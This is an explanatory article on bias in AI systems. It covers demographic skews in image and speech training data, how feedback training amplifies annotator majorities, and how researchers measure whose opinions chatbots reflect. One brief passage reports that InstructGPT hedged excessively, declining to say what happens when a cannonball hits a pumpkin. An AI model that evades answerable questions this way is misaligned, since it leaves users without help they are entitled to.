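Part of the problem seemed to lie among managers and executives, where the model missed 41.2 per cent of high-earning women and 15.7 per cent of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available facts, such as education and age, may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job descriptions would help more than more rows from the same census.

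In a second test, on book reviews, it appeared that more examples from the less represented sex could eliminate the gap in error between reviews of male and female authors. In a third test, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. White patients made up 70.8 per cent of the sample, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 per cent. A group's share of the data affects the error for that group but does not determine it, because some groups' outcomes are easier to predict from the notes.

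### The LAION-400M audit

Studies like these use small datasets with known groups. For the huge collections used to train image models, researchers long had to infer the link between data and behaviour, because nobody had recorded who appears in the pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) recorded this for one public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. About 9 per cent of the images were no longer available when the team downloaded them.

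The team labelled the people in the rest by machine:

1. A detection program drew a box around each person. After the team dropped boxes too small to judge, 199.9 million remained, in 107.5 million images.
2. Three AI models that can interpret pictures labelled 3 million boxes by perceived gender. The team assembled 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, split equally between "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear", and trained a classifier on most of them. For some of the "mixed" boxes, two models agreeing was enough.
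3. For race and ethnicity, the team searched the captions for country names and related words, and had the three models label 7 million of the people found. It kept people for whom all three models agreed with each other and with the caption, and trained a second classifier on seven categories plus "unclear".
4. The two classifiers then labelled all 199.9 million boxes.

About 42 per cent of the boxes showed men and 35 per cent women. For race, the classifier labelled more than half of the boxes as unclear and about 28 per cent as White, four times as many as Black, the next largest group.

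To look for links with crime, the team took every image whose caption contained one of 63 words, such as "burglar", "fraud" or "arrest". It compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole collection, leaving out images with unclear or mixed labels.

| Group | Change in share among crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
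| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People labelled Middle Eastern therefore appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected from their numbers. Their captions were also the most negative in tone. The people shown could be victims, detectives or lawyers rather than suspects, since the word list includes "homicide", "prosecution" and "acquittal". But a model that learns which faces go with which words may not learn the difference between these roles.

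### How much of a model's bias the data predicts

The most novel part of the audit compared the collection with models trained on it or on similar data. The team used thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word that appeared at least 100 times, the team took the captioned images that showed only women or only men, and measured bias in the data as the share that showed women.

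It then measured the same thing in two kinds of model. CLIP scores how well a text matches a picture, so the team checked, for example, whether "sailor" matched pictures of men better than pictures of women. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text, so the team asked for up to 100 usable pictures per word and counted the women.

Girrbach and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the bias in the training data predicted 57 to 71 per cent of the word-to-word variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it predicted 63 and 64 per cent. They summarise these results as 60 to 70 per cent. This is good evidence that simple counts of the men and women who appear with a word largely explain whether a model treats that word as male or female.

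The team did not retrain a model on altered data, so the figure shows only a correlation, although a strong one with an obvious mechanism. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had learned from parts of a larger sister collection, which the team expected to resemble the one it analysed. The figure also doesn't measure whether models exaggerate the differences in their data, because a straight line would predict a model's bias perfectly even if the model doubled every difference.

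The remaining 30 to 40 per cent has several possible sources. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more. Girrbach and colleagues think indirect links are a more promising explanation. For example, "sailor" may often occur near "captain", and "captain" near pictures of men, so that bias passes from word to word. The training procedure may also strengthen some patterns. Words with several meanings and errors in the labels would also lower the fit, even if a model copied its data exactly.

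The results for race were inconclusive. The collection was so skewed towards White people that too few of the words appeared often enough with people of other races to measure the effect.

The race labels are also much less certain than the gender labels. Two people checked 648 images, and neither they nor the classifier ever confused male with female, though they sometimes disagreed about what counted as unclear or mixed. On race, the classifier's agreement with the people was 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The two people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. A better classifier would not solve this, because people do not agree on the race of a stranger in a photograph.

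The labels record how others perceive a person's appearance, and probably favour stereotyped appearances. In the search for training examples, the three models and the caption agreed for 33.5 per cent of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7 per cent for "Latino", so the second classifier learned "Latino" from a small share of unusually recognisable examples. The gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was barely visible. If the race classifier likewise relied on surroundings, such as a war-damaged street, that could account for some of the link between "Middle Eastern" and crime words, but it is unlikely to account for all of a threefold difference.

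### Face analysis since *Gender Shades*

The best-known early evidence that skewed image data goes with uneven performance comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs' error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of two standard collections of faces that Buolamwini and Gebru examined. Developers who test a system on such a collection can miss a serious fault. If darker-skinned women are 5 per cent of the faces, an error rate of 30 per cent for them adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

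The companies responded to the publicity. A follow-up audit in 2019 found that they had substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, as summarised in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Rolf and colleagues add that companies had collected more data for the groups concerned and that overall accuracy often rose as well, so the improvement for those women had not required worse results for anyone else.

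Recent figures come from a different task, searching a database for a particular face. British police use a program to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. In late 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published National Physical Laboratory tests of how often a search wrongly returned somebody. At one of the program's lower settings, the rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, according to *Urgent clarity sought over racial bias in UK police facial recognition technology*. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men.

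The published figures do not show how much of this came from the training data. The setting that determines how similar two faces must be for the program to report a match also mattered. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that forces successfully pressed to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer possible suspects. The Home Office told Eastern Eye that it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias and would test it in early 2026 (*Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*).

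### Speech recognition

The cause is easier to see in speech recognition, because researchers can compare people who say the same words. They usually measure the *word error rate*, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. The systems got more than half the words wrong in 23 per cent of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6 per cent of the white speakers'.

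The researchers then looked for the reason and ruled out vocabulary, since the systems could produce 98 to 99 per cent of the words each group used. Public language models predicted the Black speakers' word sequences better on average, although they gave low probability to constructions like "he a pastor". The researchers also compared 206 pairs of short phrases with identical wording, such as "and my mother was a". The systems still made about twice as many errors when the speaker was Black, so the difference had to come from how they processed sound. Koenecke and colleagues thought the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers, though they could not inspect the companies' data.

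Their white speakers all came from California and their Black speakers from the eastern United States, so regional accents might have contributed. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) largely avoids this problem by using recordings from one region, the Pacific Northwest. Across four commercial systems, the average error rate was 15 per cent for white speakers, 20 per cent for African Americans, 21 per cent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23 per cent for Mexican Americans.

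Newer systems make far fewer mistakes, but the gap persists. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States reading from a shared set of prompts. All nine had their highest error rate on Black speakers. The table shows five of the models. The two named Qwen3 are the newest kind, which pass sound to a language model already trained on text.

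| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Which model is fairest depends on the measure. Of the nine models, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the lowest error rate for Black speakers, yet it makes three times as many errors for them as for white speakers. Wav2Vec2 has a much lower ratio only because its error rate is high for everyone. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting the error rates and the relative gap together.

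Some of the results don't fit the expectation that systems work best for the majority group. Whisper-large-v3 had a lower error rate for Asian speakers (3.3 per cent) than for white speakers, although white Americans presumably supply more English audio. Error rates in these recordings were also lower for women than for men, as they had been in 2020, but in another collection they were almost equal. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which tested models that transcribe sounds instead of words, also found no consistent gap between men and women. In one of its collections, error rates were highest for speakers with Latino and Asian accents.

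### Whether larger datasets remove bias

Collecting more data in the same proportions only partly helps with these problems. More examples reduce variance, which often narrows the gap between groups' error rates in percentage points. But the ratio between those rates stays roughly the same if each group's error depends mainly on its own data. The extra data also leaves the 90/10 problem unsolved and repeats any unfair judgement in the labels.

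The most direct test compares models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on its successor, which has 2 billion captioned images. Girrbach and colleagues cite two audits that found more bias with the larger collection. In one, models trained on it were more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals. The other found a stronger skew by gender and race, which Girrbach and colleagues take as a sign that a collection's make-up matters more than its size. A larger collection of web pages contains more of the same associations, and sometimes worse ones.

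The evidence is mixed on whether larger models, as opposed to larger datasets, reduce these differences. In the speech tests, the larger Qwen3 model was more accurate and more even across ethnic groups and accents than the smaller one. Whisper's largest version narrowed the gap between Black and white speakers but did worse on Indian accents than the smallest, with an error rate of 19.0 per cent against 17.6 per cent. Half its errors on those recordings were words that nobody had said, often a phrase repeated over and over. The versions may also differ in their training data, so size may not be the cause.

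The clearer successes came from choosing what to add. The face-analysis companies collected pictures of the kinds of people their programs had failed on, and in the book-review test, adding reviews from the less represented sex seemed likely to close the gap. Both cases had a correct answer to check against and an easily identified group, which a developer lacks when trying to make a chatbot reflect more views on where an ageing mother should live.

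## Whose preferences human feedback passes on

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on people's judgements of its answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Far fewer people judge the answers than wrote the web pages used in pretraining, and the method can turn the view of a slight majority of these judges into the answer the model gives almost every time.

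### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers fit a reward model to annotators' choices between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. To fit the reward model, most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is:

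P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The result depends only on the gap between the scores, since adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. Suppose answer A recommends that the ageing mother move in with the family, answer B recommends a care home, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer A. The formula gives 60 per cent when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At this stage the reward model still accurately records how the annotators split.

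Training the language model on these scores changes the proportions. Developers train it to maximise its average score minus the penalty, which is a weight multiplied by a measure of how far its probabilities have moved. With only two possible answers, the best solution is:

final odds of A = starting odds of A × exp(score gap ÷ penalty weight)

If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and the weight is 0.1, the final odds are exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1. The model then recommends the family home about 98 per cent of the time, although four in ten annotators preferred the care home.

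The table also covers the case from the previous section in which only a tenth of the web text favours the family home.

| Penalty weight | Share of A, from an even start | Share of A, from a 10% start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A low penalty weight thus has much the same effect as a low temperature. The last column shows that a modest majority of annotators can overturn a large majority in the web text. OpenAI used a weight of 0.02 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

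Real training doesn't reach these figures exactly. Developers stop before the model has fully adapted to the scores, reward models make errors, and a question has many possible answers, including ones that discuss both options. OpenAI also mixed ordinary pretraining text into this stage. But the calculation shows why an accurate reward model is not enough to preserve a minority's view.

It also shows how much can depend on whom a developer hires. Suppose annotators under 35 choose the family home 70 per cent of the time and older ones choose it 30 per cent of the time. If three-quarters of the annotators are under 35, 60 per cent of the choices favour the family home. If three-quarters are older, only 40 per cent do. In that second case, with a weight of 0.1, a model that initially recommended both options equally often would recommend the family home less than 2 per cent of the time after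 training.

### Who the annotators have been

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary demographic survey. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent. With so few respondents, each person accounts for about 5 percentage points, and the contractors who didn't answer may have differed from those who did.

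The annotators for an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text were more likely to be white and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), but feedback does not always come from Americans. Even so, the InstructGPT contractors were not free to apply Filipino or Bangladeshi customs. OpenAI selected them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75 per cent, and the researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

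OpenAI's customers also had an influence, because most of the prompts for the reward model came from them. The company had admitted most of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. About 96 per cent of the data was in English. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges all this in a section on whose preferences the model follows, and does not claim that the researchers, contractors or customers were the right people to ask.

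Developers have since become less open. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba published on six families of models, up to GPT-5. The companies often described the form of the task, such as comparing two answers, but gave little detail on how they chose and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. OpenAI added nothing about who the annotators were for GPT-4 and its successors. *Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) concludes from this review that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. The InstructGPT survey therefore remains one of the best descriptions available, though it covers 19 people who worked on a model now several generations old.

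### When annotators disagree

When two InstructGPT annotators judged the same answers, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data usually did not show whether a second person would have chosen differently.

Disagreement is common in datasets that do record several judgements per example. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to mistakes. In the others, annotators might have valued brevity or a sympathetic tone differently, for example.

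Developers often merge several judgements into one label by majority vote, which reduces a minority's influence before training begins. If one annotator in ten holds a view and three randomly chosen annotators vote on each item, that view becomes the label only 2.8 per cent of the time. If annotators are split 60/40, the labels split about 65/35.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines such votes in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on about half the posts. In 42.6 per cent of the disputed test posts, they differed only on whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive.

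Muhumuza and colleagues thought the workers disagreed because they applied different thresholds for hate, and they had some evidence that carelessness was not the main cause. The workers had also marked the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about hate and offence, 58 per cent had mostly marked the same words, and some had marked exactly the same ones.

The researchers then trained three classifiers. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from the proportion of votes for each label, so that a two-to-one vote counted as 67 and 33 per cent. The third learned to predict the labels of 106 individual annotators and averaged the predictions.

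| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong about hate or offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Individual annotators | 83% | 55% | 50% |

The most useful result is in the last column. Majority votes don't record disagreement about a post, so a classifier trained on them was often wrong with high confidence. Training on the individual labels made its confidence more appropriate but did not make its answers more accurate.

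The fall in accuracy of 22 to 28 points is harder to interpret. When three people split two to one, no single label can match all of them, so some of the fall would occur with any classifier. The study's title also suggests more than its data can show. The "minority" is whoever lost the vote on a particular post, and HateXplain doesn't record the workers' race, religion or age, so the study can't show that majority voting silenced any demographic group. It used only one dataset and one older kind of language model, BERT, and did not test reward models. Muhumuza and colleagues present the extension to chatbots as a hypothesis.

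Making people choose a single answer can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on local subjects. For each prompt, three people saw three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, but a system that picks one winner would keep only one of them. For example, a Malaysian asked when the country became independent might accept 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

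The 79 per cent figure does not establish that different cultural and historical outlooks coexist, although Chua and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they do. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers, and if each acceptance had been an independent draw at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers accepted by a majority. The figure does show that people who choose one answer over another may be happy with both, which a comparison cannot record.

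### Which opinions reward models score highly

Researchers can also test reward models directly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven openly available reward models on OpinionQA, the collection of American survey questions. Elle had each model score each possible answer to a question separately, then converted the scores into percentages with the exponential formula from Bradley-Terry so that they could be compared with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Elle did the same with PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries.

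The overall match depended mainly on the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.93 against all PRISM participants together and the worst scored 0.73. But the models tended to match the same groups better. When OpinionQA's groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best, and matched people with incomes below $30,000 comparatively well. They matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes less well.

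This pattern would be surprising if reward models simply passed on the opinions of young graduates. The method may explain part of it. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores will produce nearly equal percentages, which match the answers of a divided group better than those of a group that mostly agrees. So a good match doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned a group's opinions.

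The models ranked income groups very similarly (a correlation of 0.91) and age groups fairly similarly (0.80), but they agreed less on education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). Elle also tried adding a description of a person to the prompt to make the scores fit that person's group better. This had little effect, and most models matched the groups at least as well without it.

Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, used one question format in the main experiments and did not train any language models with the scores. Companies' reward models may differ. Researchers have given chatbots the same surveys to measure a separate effect, the shift in chatbots' opinions after feedback training.

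### Identical answers, different scores

More recently, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model's score for an answer depends on the race or gender mentioned in the question. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "black" or "white", or "female" or "male". They used pairs where this should make no difference, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers kept only answers without any of the racial or gendered words under study, so that they could score the same text under both prompts.

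The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, tended to give higher scores under the white and male prompts.

| | White compared with black | Male compared with female |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons where the first prompt got the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Difference for answers written to the first prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Difference for answers written to the second prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

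The first two rows matter least for training, though they look the most alarming, because the training method in this study compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt about a man gets an extra 0.24, the answers' order and the gaps between them stay the same.

The last two rows show a problem that does affect training. Answers gained more from the white or male prompt if the language model had written them for that prompt. This bonus is half the difference between the two rows, or about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. The reward model therefore favours answers tailored to the group in the prompt, even when the group should be irrelevant and the answer never mentions it.

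By the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 0.15 shifts an even choice between two otherwise equal answers only to about 54 to 46. But training enlarges small gaps. In the two-answer example with a penalty weight of 0.1, the split would become about 81 to 19.

Demir and colleagues also trained a small language model with this reward model. Its answers improved, but the gap in how it treated the two versions of a prompt grew, both in yes-or-no decisions and in longer answers. Four modified training methods slowed this growth but didn't prevent it. The experiment covers one reward model and two pairs of groups, and it doesn't trace the bonus to particular annotators. An AI model also decided which prompts should get the same answer whoever they mention. Still, the experiment shows that feedback training can add unequal treatment even when the starting model has very little.

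### What annotators are for

Whether a developer needs a representative panel depends on what it wants annotators to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may *extend* the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider. They may give *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority* to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

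| Role | Whom to hire | What to do when they disagree with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Overrule them |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Reconsider the developer's own belief |
| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a cross-section of the community | Record the community's view, including its divisions |
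| Authority | A random, representative sample | Follow their decision |

An unrepresentative panel is not a flaw when annotators have the first role. If OpenAI wants 40 contractors to reproduce its researchers' judgements, adding older or more religious contractors helps only if they are good at predicting what the researchers would choose. Critics can still object that a few researchers should not decide how a chatbot advises millions of families, and Coyne agrees that this role risks elitism and paternalism. But that objection is to the role itself, so hiring a more varied group and training them to agree with the researchers would not answer it.

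For evidence about facts, expertise matters more than representativeness. Polling a cross-section of the public, for example, would be a poor way to set the dose of a medicine. Variety can still help, because people in a particular situation may notice harms that others miss. A wheelchair user might see that advice to move the mother into an upstairs bedroom is useless, so the panel needs someone with that experience even if wheelchair users are a small share of the population.

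Annotators need to be representative if their judgments serve as evidence of public opinion. A panel with nobody over 65, for example, is poor evidence of what a whole country finds offensive. Representativeness matters even more when annotators have the authority to make decisions, because they are unelected and their only claim to that authority is being a fair sample of the public. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature" and says the developer must also agree to accept its decisions. Panels chosen by lot are one attempt to put this idea into practice.

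Coyne recommends using separate processes for separate qualities. For example, the developer would decide on a chatbot's tone, and the public would decide whether it should take a position on a disputed election. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open who decides when two qualities conflict. The question about the mother would also be hard to assign, because it involves medical facts, local custom and a choice that may belong to her alone.

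The roles also make some contradictions easier to see. If a company says its annotators represent the public but dismisses those who disagree with its staff, the panel lacks the independence that would give it authority. Coyne warns that such a company may seem to have handed over responsibility for its system while keeping control.

### Choices without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an annotator's choice often isn't meaningful, although all three roles assume it is. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot, influenced by the wording. Annotators who agree in substance may also understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as comforting.

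The researchers looked for this in feedback data by finding cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, about a fifth of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17 per cent of the ratings for pairs of requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

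These errors did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed in 18.6 per cent of cases.

The evidence is limited because the PluriHarms comparison used only seven pairs of prompts, three of which had the same meaning. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of a real preference. Someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, so removing inconsistent people could favour strict judges over thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

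The objection nevertheless changes how to read a 60/40 split. If half the annotators have no view and choose at random, the rest could be divided 70/30. If annotators choose an answer because of its wording or its place on the screen, there may be no majority view, yet training would enlarge the gap in the same way. In PluriHarms, annotators' demographic characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not solve this problem by hiring different groups or a more representative panel.

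### When developers write the rules

Written instructions to annotators shaped models even when people made all the comparisons between answers. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and its researchers suspected that this was why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say.

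AI feedback gives more influence to the people who write such rules. In *constitutional AI*, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model takes over the annotators' task. It is given a written principle and two answers, and chooses the answer that better fits the principle. Developers can then train a reward model on these choices as before. Coyne notes that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback and has done about as well or better on benchmarks. Chalkidis describes a growing reliance on data that models generate from stated objectives.

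Suppose the AI judge follows a principle that an older person's independence comes first. It might then prefer the care home in 95 of 100 comparisons, even if human annotators would have split 60/40 the other way. The score gap in favour of the care home would be ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Even with a penalty weight of 1, which would have kept the annotators' split, the trained model would recommend the care home 95 per cent of the time. Whoever writes the principle could reverse this result by putting family duties first instead, without hiring or dismissing anyone.

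The people who write the principles only partly control how the AI judge applies them. The judge has to interpret words such as "independence" or "harmful", and it learned their meaning from pretraining text and, usually, from earlier human feedback. The vaguer a principle is, the more room it leaves for the views of people who wrote web pages or worked as annotators years before, and the less influence its writer has.

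That makes it important to know who writes the rules and how they choose them. Nearly all the companies whose documents Chalkidis examined had settled on the same broad aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but it was often unclear who had chosen these aims, and the companies rarely explained which should take priority when two conflict. Anthropic's constitution is more open than most, because it is published and its main author is named. Outsiders can read a published rule and object to a particular sentence, which they cannot do with thousands of private comparisons. But they can do little to change the sentence unless the company gives somebody else a say in writing it.

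## How researchers measure whose opinions a model gives

Researchers usually put survey questions to a finished model and measure how closely its answers match those of each group of people who took the same survey. But some results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

### OpinionQA

The team behind the brief from Stanford HAI set the pattern in 2023 with OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions. They come from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, most with thousands of respondents. Pew also recorded who the respondents were, so the team could work out how each of 60 groups had answered, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. The method has three steps:

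1. Give the model a question and its lettered options, without saying who is asking.
2. Read the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next thing it writes. Ignore anything else it might write, set aside the option of refusing to answer, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100 per cent.
3. Compare the result with the percentage of a group's members who chose each option.

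This method treats the probability a model gives each answer as if it were the share of a population choosing that answer. A model that gives option A a probability of 70 per cent and option B 30 per cent perfectly matches a group split 70/30, and is a worse match for a group in which everyone chose A.

Survey options often have an order, and "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". The team therefore measured the gap with the *Wasserstein distance*, the least effort needed to turn one set of percentages into the other. Effort here means the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of places they move. The *representativeness score* is then:

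score = average over all questions of [1 − distance ÷ (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, so N − 1 is the largest possible distance. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale on every question.

Suppose a survey asks how much responsibility adult children have for housing an ageing parent, with four options from "none" to "a great deal". A model always picks the last option, while a group's answers are spread evenly across all four. To match the model, a quarter of the group's answers would have to move three places, a quarter two places and a quarter one place. The distance is 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.5. The largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5.

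A second group, in which 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent chose the four options, shows a less obvious property of the score.

| Model's behaviour | Score against an even group | Score against a 10/20/30/40 group |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the last option | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Always picks the third option | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gives all four the same probability | 1.00 | 0.83 |

A model that always gives the second group's most popular answer, "A great deal", scores lower than one that picks at random, because models score higher when they reproduce a group's disagreements. Reproducing disagreements is useful for simulating a poll, but someone who asks a chatbot about an ageing mother sees only one reply.

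### Which Americans the models resembled in 2023

The team tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. All 60 groups were closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

The base models, which had only been pretrained, gave opinions closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income people, and to people without a religion. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models, so feedback training did not affect every model the same way. All nine models matched some groups poorly, including Mormons and the groups mentioned earlier: Americans who were older, widowed or frequently attended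 worship.

Feedback training also made some models much more certain. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option, and its answers implied that over 99 per cent of people approved of Joe Biden. As the table above shows, such a model loses points even when it picks a group's most popular answer. The team therefore also compared text-davinci-003 with exaggerated versions of each political group, in which the most common answers were made even more common. The model's answers were closest to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates. One would expect this if feedback training turns a majority among annotators into a near-certainty in the model, as in the 60/40 example in the previous section.

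Labels such as "liberal" describe an average over many subjects. Both text-davinci-003 and its predecessor were closest to conservatives on religion.

### Comparing models with countries

OpinionQA covers only Americans. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the approach with GlobalOpinionQA, which uses questions from international surveys. By default, the Anthropic model they tested gave answers most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language did not reliably make the model's answers more like those of that language's speakers.

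Many later studies use the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family and politics since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 93,728 people in 64 countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reviews this earlier work. In one study, five GPT models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Another tested seven models and found the best matches with the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and the worst with Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Chile's place among the best matches suggests that a country's wealth and use of English don't fully explain the results.

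Czolgowski and Iyasele then tested whether models favour the country they come from. They had one American, one Polish and one Chinese model each answer as 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was not in the seventh wave. The only question was how important God is in one's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and people's, divided by the maximum distance, so lower is better.

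| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

None of the models did best on its home population, and the match between Qwen, the Chinese model, and Chinese people was the worst of the nine matches. Qwen gave moderate to high ratings even when answering as Chinese people, although 52 per cent of the Chinese respondents had chosen a rating of 1.

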